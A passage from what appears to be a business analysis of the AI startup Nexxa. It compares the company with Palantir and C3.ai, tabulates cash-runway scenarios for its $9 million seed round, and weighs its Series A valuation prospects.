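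Wehn told TechIntelPro that he plans to start small with each customer and expand, a pattern also seen at Palantir. In the third quarter of 2025, Palantir's net dollar retention was 134%, meaning existing customers were spending 34% more than a year earlier, after accounting for those who cut back or left. At that rate, a Nexxa customer that started at $100,000 would take nearly four years to reach $300,000. Nexxa has not published a comparable figure. Its accelerator profile mentions a "100% activation rate on all projects", which probably means that every customer started using the system. That rate doesn't measure renewals, and Nexxa may have had few to count when the profile appeared.

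Other companies have found Palantir hard to copy. C3.ai sells AI software to some of the same industries and has worked with Shell, Dow and the oilfield-services company Baker Hughes. In *Where Palantir Won & C3 Didn’t*, LNS Research considers both companies' platforms technically sophisticated but finds that C3.ai has not consistently repeated its best results with other customers. C3.ai has since changed its chief executive and cut its workforce significantly. Its experience is a reason not to judge Nexxa's business by Siemens or one unnamed Fortune 100 company.

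### How long $9 million lasts

How long Nexxa has to improve these numbers depends mainly on its headcount, and the sources give different figures. The undated accelerator profile lists nine employees, and Built In lists 30. Both could be right if Nexxa hired quickly after the seed round. But Simplify estimates that headcount grew only 3% in a year and fell 10% over two years, which is hard to believe for a company founded in 2024 that has since raised two rounds.

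The table is based on the assumptions that each employee costs $250,000 a year, including a share of computing, travel and office costs, and that Nexxa started spending the $9 million when it announced the round in January 2026. It excludes any money left from the pre-seed round.

| Staff and customer payments | Net spending a year | The money runs out |
|---|---|---|
| 9 employees, no payments | $2.25 million | January 2030 |
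| 30 employees, no payments | $7.5 million | Around the end of March 2027 |
| 30 employees, $2 million a year from customers | $5.5 million | September 2027 |
| Growth from 9 to 30 employees in the first year, no payments | $4.9 million, then $7.5 million | August 2027 |

The last two cases are probably the most realistic. Engineers in Germany or France may cost less than $250,000, which would make the money last longer, while the large computing bills some AI companies run up would use it up sooner. Axios reported that Nexxa plans to raise its Series A in early 2027, which would leave about half a year of cash in either of those two cases. A company with much less than that has little bargaining power, because investors know it cannot wait.

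Nexxa may need longer than that. Most of the startups in Walker's Carta data had not raised a Series A two years after their seed round, a point Nexxa will reach in January 2028. Some raised one later, and others were acquired, became profitable or closed. If Nexxa had 30 employees and no new investment in mid-2027, it would have to find more paying customers, cut staff or ask its existing investors for a smaller bridge investment.

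Nexxa's 2026 revenue will strongly affect the outcome of its Series A. Its fundraising target implies a valuation of $111 million to $167 million. That would be 11 to 17 times annual revenue if revenue reached $9.8 million, but 37 to 56 times if it reached only $3 million. Investors sometimes pay the higher multiples for fast-growing AI companies, but they would want good evidence that customers renew and that deployments are taking less time.

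The stock market has made such prices harder to defend. When Palantir reported its results in November 2026, its shares rose and then fell as a sell-off spread through AI stocks, according to Gerut. There are no data yet on whether the fall has affected seed or Series A rounds, because the quarter has not ended and many rounds become public only months after investors agree to them. Palantir also lost nearly 19% of its market value in about a month in late 2025, as investors grew wary of expensive AI stocks, but that fall had no obvious effect on startups. AI companies still received more than 60% of the venture capital on Carta's platform in the following quarter.

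If private valuations dropped by a quarter, Nexxa could still raise $20 million, but it would have to sell 24% of the company instead of the usual 18%. Investors might also become more selective, which would be worse for Nexxa than a lower price if its 2026 revenue fell well short of the plan.
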